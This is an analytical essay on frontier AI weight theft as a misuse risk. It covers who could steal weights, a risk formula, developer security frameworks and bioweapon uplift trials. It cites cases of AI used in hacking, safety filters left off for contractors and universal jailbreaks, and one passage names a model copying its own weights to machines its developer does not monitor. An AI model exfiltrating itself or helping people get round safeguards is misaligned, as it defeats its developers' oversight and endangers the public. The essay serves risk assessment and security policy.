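Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, went further than almost any other private group in trying to build chemical and biological weapons. It had thousands of followers, including trained chemists and biologists, and its own production plant. Zhang puts the cost of its sarin programme at about $69 million in 2026 dollars. Its two main sarin attacks, in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed about 20 people and injured thousands. The cult also tried for years to make biological weapons and released some of what it made. These releases caused no known deaths, partly because its anthrax came from a harmless vaccine strain.

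By comparison, the September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, according to Zhang, and killed almost 3,000 people. Aum spent about 75 times as much and killed far fewer. This helps to explain why so few terrorists have tried biological weapons, and why AI might change their minds. Aum had money, time and scientists, but its scientists lacked practical experience. Zhang cites research by Ouagrham-Gormley which found that a lack of practical know-how limits weapons programmes more than a lack of written knowledge does. A model that could supply some of this know-how would be most useful to a group like Aum, which already had the other resources.

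Aum might have been able to steal a model's weights. It had more money than RAND assumes for an OC4 operation, though none of a state's other advantages, and it had experience stealing secrets. In December 1994, members got into a Mitsubishi Heavy Industries laboratory in Hiroshima to take laser research, with help from a follower who worked there. In 2000, Tokyo police found that companies run by cult members had written software for the Defence Agency and dozens of large businesses. A modern Aum might have a follower at an AI developer or one of its suppliers. Aum is the clearest historical counterexample to the mismatch argument, but there have been very few groups like it.

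Most terrorists have far fewer resources. Zhang cites a study by Oftedal of 40 plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. One month's rent for a server able to run a large model would use most of $50,000. Many plots are also too short to include a theft that takes months. In 272 American cases where researchers could date the preparations, at least half took 95 days or less. But anyone ambitious enough to want a frontier model would not be a typical terrorist, so these figures may not apply to them.

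### Zhang's profile of an attacker

Zhang argues that developers describe potential attackers too vaguely. One developer's policy refers to a "low-skilled actor" without defining the term, and others describe no attacker. Two companies can therefore seem to be measuring the same risk while imagining quite different people. Zhang proposes a profile with six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers. The table gives Zhang's two worked examples and a rough placement of Aum, for which only the money tier comes from Zhang.

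| Attribute | Radicalised researcher | Small criminal group | Aum Shinrikyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill with AI | Runs their own model (2 of 5) | Builds tools around models (3 of 5) | Not applicable |
| Knowledge of the field | Can plan an approach (3 of 5) | Knows the concepts (2 of 5) | Educated to skilled (3–4 of 5) |
| Organisation | One person (1 of 5) | Five people with an informal leader (2 of 5) | A large institution (5 of 5) |
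| Infrastructure | A shared university laboratory (2 of 4) | Its own attack tools and rented systems (3 of 4) | Its own production plant (3 of 4) |
| Money | Under $1,000 (1 of 5) | $50,000 to $1 million (3 of 5) | Over $10 million (5 of 5) |
| Time | One to six months (4 of 5) | One day to one week (2 of 5) | Over six months (5 of 5) |

Neither of Zhang's examples could plausibly steal well-guarded weights. The researcher has almost no money, and the criminal group plans in days, whereas an OC3 operation takes months. The researcher might not be able to use a stolen copy either. Zhang describes this person as having hardly used AI beyond ordinary consumer services, but assigns them a tier for people who run their own models. The profile also has no entry for motive, so it covers what people could do but not what they want.

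Because the profile's attributes vary separately, a small change can remove the mismatch. If the radicalised researcher worked at an AI developer instead of a university, they might be able to reach the weights without hacking, even though Zhang's infrastructure tier would stay the same. That tier covers any restricted access that comes with a job.

### People who already have access

The mismatch argument is weakest for an insider with a cause, because access replaces most of the skill and money that a theft would otherwise take. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk, but they disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the company cut this number to a few dozen at most, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

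The risk grows with the number of people who have access to the weights. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that one person in 100,000 would help carry out a mass killing if they had the means. The chance of including at least one such person would be 0.03% if 30 randomly chosen people had access, and about 3% if 3,000 did. Companies don't hire at random, and vetting should lower the risk, but a group that placed or recruited an employee would raise it.

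Most insiders with a cause probably wouldn't want to kill anyone. They might publish the weights because they believe in open models, or to embarrass their employer, and somebody else might then misuse them. An insider who did want mass casualties would still need a laboratory and skill in biology. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who had access to the pathogen and enough expertise to use it without AI. Few people at an AI company have both a laboratory and that expertise, so the greatest danger would be an employee who passed the weights to a group that had them.

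Weights are also easier to steal from a weakly guarded partner or contractor. If a developer keeps its own copies at SL4 but gives another to a cloud company at SL2, a skilled criminal may be able to steal the cloud company's copy. RAND notes that a single less secure copy within a company is also enough for a theft. The earlier leak of Mistral's Miqu model came from a customer's employee.

Anthropic's contractors show how badly vetting can fail, although the case involved use of its models, not theft of weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people used Anthropic's models through platforms for collecting human feedback. From May 2025 until April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on those platforms. Outside vendors vetted these people, and Anthropic admitted that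 many vendors could not have screened out even its lower tier of weapon-maker. If one person in 100,000 were willing to help with a mass killing, a rate invented for illustration, a group of 50,000 would have about a 39% chance of including at least one. Such a person could have used the models without these filters and without stealing anything, so a company that gives contractors this access may be more likely to help a terrorist through a contractor than through a theft.

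### Thieves who share the model

If a criminal group stole the weights and sold access, people who want to commit mass killings could use the model without being able to steal it themselves. Such a group might get the weights if the developer's security was below SL3. Most of its customers would want help with fraud or hacking, but the group might not know or care what the rest were doing.

Criminals have some reason to be careful, because a mass killing would bring far more police attention than ordinary fraud. After the DarkSide ransomware gang shut down an American fuel pipeline in 2021, it said its goal was to make money without causing problems for society, and promised to check its partners' targets. A gang selling access to a stolen model might similarly block questions about pathogens. But its filters would probably be cruder than a frontier developer's, and it would have no reason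 to report a customer to the police.

A state that stole a model and wanted to sell it would probably sell it to other states. Banerjee assumes that only countries racing to build the most advanced AI would buy one. This is plausible at a price of $100 million or more, since few terrorist groups could pay that much. Such a sale would spread the model among governments without helping terrorists much, at least until one of those governments lost control of it.

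A state might also give a stolen model to an armed group it supports as a proxy. States have often given proxies missiles and drones, but there is no well-documented case of a state giving one a biological weapon. The state could face retaliation for an attack it hadn't approved, or the disease could spread to its own people. Letting a proxy use a model is less risky for the state than handing over a pathogen, particularly if the state runs the model on its own servers and can see what the group asks.

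The sponsor could still misjudge the group. In 2014 a missile from a Russian army launcher, fired from territory held by Russian-backed separatists in Ukraine, destroyed a Malaysian airliner and killed 298 people. Investigators have not shown that anyone meant to hit a civilian plane. A proxy with a powerful model might also do more damage than its sponsor wanted, most likely through hacking or better conventional weapons. The weapons cell in Yemen that used Claude to write missile software shows that such groups already want this kind of help.

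### Whether AI is creating more capable thieves

The skills needed to steal weights may become less rare. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes an operation, partly run by undergraduates at a Chinese university, that had Claude search for software flaws around the clock. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues rated even a capable professional working alone at only 2 out of 5 for finding and using such a flaw. Finding flaws is clearly getting easier, though the operation's findings were only possible flaws, and finding a real one in network equipment falls far short of stealing a model.

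Three Hacktron researchers came close to a frontier developer's most valuable assets when they reached OpenAI's code store with an Anthropic model's help, though they did not reach the weights. Their team was far smaller than the ten professionals in RAND's OC3 class. RAND defines its classes partly by the number of skilled people, and AI agents may be able to do some of those people's work. Running a hundred agents for a month costs about $200,000 on rented chips, which is well within an OC3 budget. Anthropic now says that high-risk hackers differ from low-risk ones in how well they get AI systems to work together, not in technical skill.

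Agents can't replace everything a state has, however. RAND's OC4 also includes informants, physical operations, legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. A gang with excellent software would have none of these. Developers can also use their newest models to find flaws in their own systems before outsiders get similar models. But some attacks depend on mistakes that better software won't necessarily prevent. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts about the theft of research secrets. The experts thought several methods were feasible even for amateurs, mainly because of human and procedural failures. Weights are harder to take than a secret that someone can repeat in conversation, but a careless employee can make either easier to steal.

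In an essay published by IFP, an American think tank, some of the experts who wrote RAND's 2024 report warn that AI models will increasingly empower adversaries with fewer resources. They call for a national sprint towards SL5.

Banerjee considers whether AI could help weak groups steal weights, but says he isn't worried about them because state thieves "would be worse and scarier". If a small gang could break into a frontier developer, several governments could probably do so more easily, and they would have more chips and engineers to use what they took. This argument is persuasive for hacking and surveillance, but much less so for biological terrorism, because a small group may be willing to carry out an attack that a stronger government would not. For this harm, even a slight chance that such a group could steal the weights might matter more than a near certainty that a state could.

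Banerjee's list of thieves also includes a model that copies its own weights to machines its developer does not monitor. This thief fits none of RAND's classes, and the mismatch argument doesn't apply to it because that argument is about what people want.

### Which thieves would do which harm

The table combines what each possible thief could steal with what it would probably do. The entries are rough judgements that assume a frontier model protected at SL3, which should stop most criminals and many insiders.

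| Possible thief | Could it get the weights? | Biological attack | Cyberattack | Surveillance | Conventional weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading cyber power | Probably | Unlikely, but might help a secret programme | Very likely | Very likely | Likely |
| State's proxy | Only through its sponsor | Very unlikely | Likely | Possible | Likely |
| Criminal group | Seldom | Very unlikely, except through a customer | Very likely | Possible, for paying clients | Unlikely |
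| Insider with a cause | Sometimes | Very rare, but potentially the worst case | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Group seeking mass casualties | Very rarely, unless it has an insider | Likely to try | Possible | Little use for it | Likely |

The mismatch between ability and intent is clearest in the column for biological attacks. The states most able to steal the weights are unlikely to release a pathogen, and the groups most likely to try usually can't steal the weights. The remaining risk comes mostly from unlikely chains of events that could cause enormous harm, such as an insider joining an extremist group or a second thief stealing the model from the first.

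For cyberattacks, the groups that could steal a model are nearly the same as those that would use it for mass harm, because a state or gang needs the same skills to steal a model as to use it against other targets. CyberScoop reports that a Russian-aligned group in Anthropic's threat report attacked more than 20 government and defence organisations in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group already used AI to rebuild its malware, so it would know how to use a stronger model that never refused.

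Surveillance is similar. The same group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. Anthropic also reports misuse by commercial spyware vendors and state propaganda institutions. A government that already has its people's messages and phone records is an obvious user for a private model, even if a cheap open-weight one could do much of the work. Surveillance rarely kills many people at once, but it can help a government find and imprison its opponents.

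Designing conventional weapons is harder to classify, because armies do it legally and most governments wouldn't regard it as misuse. The Russian-aligned group also stole the development software for a drone's vision system and spent days working out how it was built. Its members, or the people they work for, evidently wanted to steal technology and use it in weapons. A stolen model could speed up such work, but states that can steal one usually have weapons engineers already. A poorly funded proxy might gain more, if its sponsor let it use the model.

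These differences affect how much security a developer needs against each harm. For biological terrorism, most of the benefit probably comes from securing every copy to SL3, which would stop most gangs and make insider theft much harder. Reaching SL4 or SL5 would mainly keep out states. That would do more to prevent state hacking and surveillance, and would also remove the risk that a state loses its stolen copy to someone more willing to kill.

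## Counting theft in an estimate of misuse risk

One formula can combine the chance of a theft, the harm a stolen copy could do and the thief's likely behaviour with the risk from people who misuse the developer's own service:

$$R = A + t \times f \times O.$$

$R$ is the total yearly risk of serious misuse. $A$ is the part that comes through the safeguarded service, and $t$ is the chance that somebody steals the weights in a given year. $O$ is the yearly risk if the developer openly released the same model, and $f$ is the share of $O$ that one theft would cause. $A$ and $O$ can be in expected deaths or any other measure of harm, as long as both use the same one.

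### An invented case

Suppose $A$ is 1, $O$ is 20 and $t$ is 5%. A thief who keeps the model private might cause a twentieth of the harm that an open release would, so $f$ is 0.05. Theft then adds 0.05 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.05, and the total rises from 1 to 1.05. If the weights leak to the public, $f$ is 1, so theft adds 0.05 × 1 × 20 = 1 and the total doubles to 2.

Even a small chance of a leak can therefore matter more than everything else a thief is likely to do. If one thief in ten lets the weights leak and the other nine keep them private, the average $f$ is 0.145 and theft adds 0.145. The leaks account for about 70% of that.

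The formula slightly overstates the effect of a leak. $O$ already includes people who would otherwise have misused the service, so adding $A$ counts them twice. Here the correct addition would be 0.95 instead of 1, a difference that hardly matters while $O$ is much larger than $A$.

How long the copy stays dangerous matters more. A theft keeps adding to the risk in later years, until open models match the stolen one. If they take six months, the theft brings the risk forward by half a year. If no open model becomes as good at helping with a particular weapon for four years, the theft adds four years of risk from that weapon.

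The value of $f$ also depends on the harm. A state's private copy might have an $f$ near zero for bioterrorism and a much higher one for hacking. For some kinds of hacking, $f$ could exceed 1, because an open release also gives defenders the model. A careful estimate would treat each harm and each kind of thief separately.

### As the service gets safer

Better filters and monitoring lower $A$ but leave $O$ unchanged, because a thief doesn't face them. As they improve, theft makes up a growing share of the total. The table keeps $O$ at 20 and $t$ at 5%.

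| Risk through the service ($A$) | Theft's share if the thief keeps the model | Theft's share if it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 17% |
| 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 83% |

With $A$ at 0.2, even perfect filters could remove only another 0.2 of risk. Halving the chance of theft would remove 0.5 if stolen weights always leaked, but only 0.025 if thieves always kept them private. A company choosing between better filters and better security therefore needs some estimate of how likely thieves are to leak the weights.

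For a well-defended service, $O$ could plausibly be 20 times $A$. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic repeated an earlier forecast that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on at most 10% to 20% of days. If misusers had free use of the model on those days and none on the others, $A$ would be at most 10% to 20% of $O$. The share is probably lower, because Anthropic expects a weapons project to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and it knew of no such public jailbreak in the previous six months. This calculation leaves out jailbreaks that people keep private.

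It also leaves out mistakes by the company. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that a few contractors had obtained a key that gave them unrestricted conversations with Mythos Preview. The same risk report covered the months when contractors' conversations ran without biology filters, which The Next Web considered the most serious item in it. Nobody stole weights in either case, so both lapses belong in $A$.

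Tse and colleagues argue that developers of open models should act on earlier warning signs than developers of closed ones. The same capability is more likely to cause harm in an open model, because a closed model's filters and access controls reduce the risk. By the same reasoning, a closed developer that accepts a higher capability threshold is relying on nobody stealing the weights.

### Risk before release

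While a developer tests a model privately, the public can't use it, so $A$ is close to zero, but the model can still be stolen. At a yearly rate of 5%, the chance of a theft during two months of testing is about 0.9%. A theft at that stage may also do more harm than a later one, since defenders have had no time to prepare.

Some models are never released to the public. The Next Web reports that Anthropic disclosed in August an internal model, called Model 2, which it has no plans to release. Outsiders could misuse such a model only by stealing it or breaking into the systems that run it.

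Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, requires a published risk report every three to six months. Under the version in force from July, the report must cover all of Anthropic's public models, but it must cover an internal model only if that model poses much greater risks than earlier ones, either by pursuing harmful goals of its own or by automating research. An unreleased model that was unusually good at helping people make biological weapons might not meet either condition. Anthropic can choose to include such a model anyway, but readers can't assume that the published misuse estimate covers theft of unreleased models.

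OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) distinguishes between two levels of dangerous capability. A model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. This requirement was fairly abstract until 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and its Astra model approached the Critical level for hacking. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited both events as reasons to strengthen monitoring and containment throughout training.

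### Which thieves the developers plan for

Of the three leading American developers, Anthropic does the most to count theft as part of misuse risk. At each of two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, it recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its model won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. The argument has to cover both use of the product and "theft of model weights".

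A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft for models at this threshold. The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the world's few leading specialists. For such models, Anthropic recommends security at roughly RAND's SL4, the level meant to stop most state operations.

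But these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone. At both thresholds, it plans to keep protections at least as strong as its existing standard, ASL-3. In February, Anthropic believed that this standard made theft difficult for most attackers, excluding state-backed attackers and sophisticated insiders. So at the higher threshold, the company recommends defences against states but promises only a standard that doesn't cover them. It may do more than it promises. By April 2026, according to the version history from Anthropic (2026), it had started ambitious research projects on security, though its policy links these to the automation of research, not to weapons.

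The standard has also become narrower. ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an archive's summary of an older version, describes protection against theft by non-state adversaries. Anthropic once explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In May 2025, the month it first released a model under the standard, it excluded all sophisticated insiders. The standard might therefore not cover an extremist who worked at the company and knew its systems well, even one with no help from a government.

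Anthropic's February risk report included theft in its estimate. It listed several ways someone might get lasting help with a known chemical or biological weapon, two of which involve stolen weights. In one, the attacker steals the model and uses it privately, so $f$ is low. In the other, a thief makes an unprotected version widely available and the attacker uses that, so $f$ is close to 1. Anthropic considered both unlikely and rated its models' overall contribution to this risk as very low but not negligible. It gave no figures for $t$ or $f$.

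Part of the reasoning about the public version is weak. Anthropic argued that a thief would have to make the model generally available without the company noticing and acting to shut it down. The company might be able to shut down a website selling access, but it could not recover the file once thousands of people had downloaded it. Anthropic's claim about security also doesn't cover states, so theft by a state adds little risk only if the state would keep its copy to itself and not use it to make such weapons.

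OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has separate requirements for misuse safeguards, misalignment safeguards and security controls, according to the online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI can therefore judge its misuse safeguards sufficient without estimating what would happen if the security failed. The critique also argues that misuse of biology and hacking skills is fairly low-stakes for a model on an online service, because people would probably notice small cases before a large one and the developer could withdraw the model. This is a reasonable argument about $A$, though it is weaker for biology, where the first successful attack could be the large one. It doesn't apply to a stolen copy, because the developer can't monitor or withdraw it.

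OpenAI's safety framework may soon change, because Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting it in August. Three months earlier, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate document explaining how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, and described the older framework as the foundation of those practices.

Google DeepMind also keeps security separate from its safeguards against misuse. Version 3 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, recommends roughly SL2, the level RAND designed to stop individual professional hackers, for models that reach its misuse thresholds. DeepMind relies on the mismatch argument described earlier, that the people most likely to make weapons are bad at stealing weights. That reasoning fails if a syndicate steals the weights and the weights later leak.

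| Developer | Thieves it plans to stop | Thieves it leaves out | How theft enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Most attackers | States and sophisticated insiders | Part of the risk estimate, without figures |
| Anthropic, new weapons | At least the same attackers; it recommends SL4 for the industry | States and sophisticated insiders, unless it exceeds its promise | Part of the argument it recommends |
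| OpenAI | It lists security controls without naming a RAND class | Unclear | A separate security duty |
| Google DeepMind | Individual professional hackers | Criminal syndicates, many insiders and states | A separate security duty, based on who would misuse the model |

### A safety case for the service

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary AI assistant. The developer first hires people to attack the safeguards and estimates how much effort it takes to evade them. It then uses that estimate in a mathematical model of how many would-be misusers the effort would deter and how much harm the rest would do. As the developer learns of new jailbreaks after release, it can update its risk estimate and respond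 if the risk gets too high.

This is a good way to estimate $A$, and more explicit than anything in the three companies' frameworks. But the calculation starts from the effort needed to evade the service's safeguards, which a thief who runs the model privately doesn't have to make. A developer could successfully make Clymer and colleagues' argument and still have weights that are easy to steal. It would need a second argument about theft, which could reuse much of the first. Setting the effort of evasion to zero in the same mathematical model would give a rough estimate of $O$.

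### Capability without the safeguards

Evidence about $O$ has to come from models with their safeguards removed. In a June 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced actors with chemical or biological weapons, but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, the company's threshold for new weapons. The same system card describes the model's cybersecurity safeguards as extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. That is evidence about $A$, and a reader who saw only that part might think the model much safer than it would be if stolen.

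The findings that the model could help with weapons and that it did not cross the threshold can both be true, because the threshold is high. A model might save a team of trained biologists months of work and still be unable to replace the rare specialist they would otherwise have to recruit. But Anthropic had revised the threshold only two weeks earlier, which it said was to describe the danger better, and Thezvi complains that the company changed the standard when it assessed the model. The finding that the model did not cross the threshold is therefore less informative than the finding that it could help.

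That finding is especially relevant to theft because it concerns well-resourced actors, who are also the most likely to steal a model. It doesn't show how many of them would try to build such a weapon or how much more likely they would be to succeed. Anthropic's August risk report, which thezvi quotes, gives rough figures for new weapons: a 1–10% chance that a given actor makes an attempt, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident.

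Multiplying these gives between one in 200,000 and one in 500 for a single actor. thezvi reports an overall range of one in 20,000 to one in 50 per decade, which is ten times higher at both ends and suggests that Anthropic had about ten actors in mind. None of the three steps concerns how the actor gets the model, so the figures are more an estimate of what might happen once an actor has it than of the chance of theft.

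Thezvi objects that the figure for attempts looks too low, because Anthropic itself believes that some secret weapons programmes already exist. If an actor is already making an attempt, that step is certain, and removing it from the calculation would raise the estimate by a factor of 10 to 100. But running a weapons programme isn't the same as trying to make something worse than COVID-19, so the right correction is probably smaller.

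Two useful experiments tested people without expertise, both with models from 2025. In a trial that Anthropic describes in its February report, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had set 2.8 times as the threshold for its stronger protections. It reports a margin of 13 points on the 63%, so the true ratio could be from about 2 to 3. Every plan contained at least one critical failure.

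In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested practical work instead of planning. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with the internet alone on laboratory tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic code. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a wide plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

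The trial is good evidence that a model can make a novice's plan look much better without much improving the novice's laboratory work. It is weak evidence about a theft today because the models are more than a year old and the participants were not the trained scientists whom a stolen model might help most. So few people completed the workflow that the trial could also have missed a doubling of the success rate.

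*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, shows how to turn such results into a yearly risk. It estimates that if AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would mean about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year.

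If that increase is $O$, a 5% yearly chance of a theft that leads to a public leak adds about 600 expected deaths a year. If the thief kept the model private, the same chance of theft would add 30 at an $f$ of 0.05, and probably far fewer, since lone attackers would rarely get to use the model. The estimate of 600 depends on AI helping another 10% of graduates. Hong and colleagues' results make an increase that large look unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models, but they can't rule it out for late-2026 models.

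### Which tests bear on theft

A test of the released model behind its filters measures $A$ but not $O$, since refusals can hide what the model knows. To estimate the effect of theft, a developer has to train a helpful-only version further for the harm in question and then test it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss before releasing its weights. The testers also need the thief's other advantages, such as unlimited attempts and months of uninterrupted use. Anthropic is most worried about jailbreaks that give lasting, accurate help across a whole project, and a stolen copy with the refusals removed would give the same kind of help.

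The models most worth stealing may get the least realistic tests. In February Anthropic said it reserved its expensive trials with human participants for models below the frontier, to decide whether they needed its stronger protections. This is sensible when choosing safeguards for a service, because the company already protects its best models. But for Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, Anthropic had to rely on the trial of Opus 4 and on automated tests, neither of which can measure how much better a real team would do with the newer model.

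For weaker models, a test without safeguards can nearly settle how much theft matters for misuse. Anthropic argues that the models it keeps under lighter protection would add little catastrophic risk even if misusers had full access to them. If that is right, $O$ is small and theft adds little misuse risk, however likely it is. This is harder to argue for a frontier model. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canada's parliament in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If a helpful-only model does poorly on a test, a thief with more time or better training data might still get more out of it.

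To find $t$, a developer has to have people try to steal the weights, because no test of the model can reveal it. None of the three frameworks gives a yearly chance of theft.
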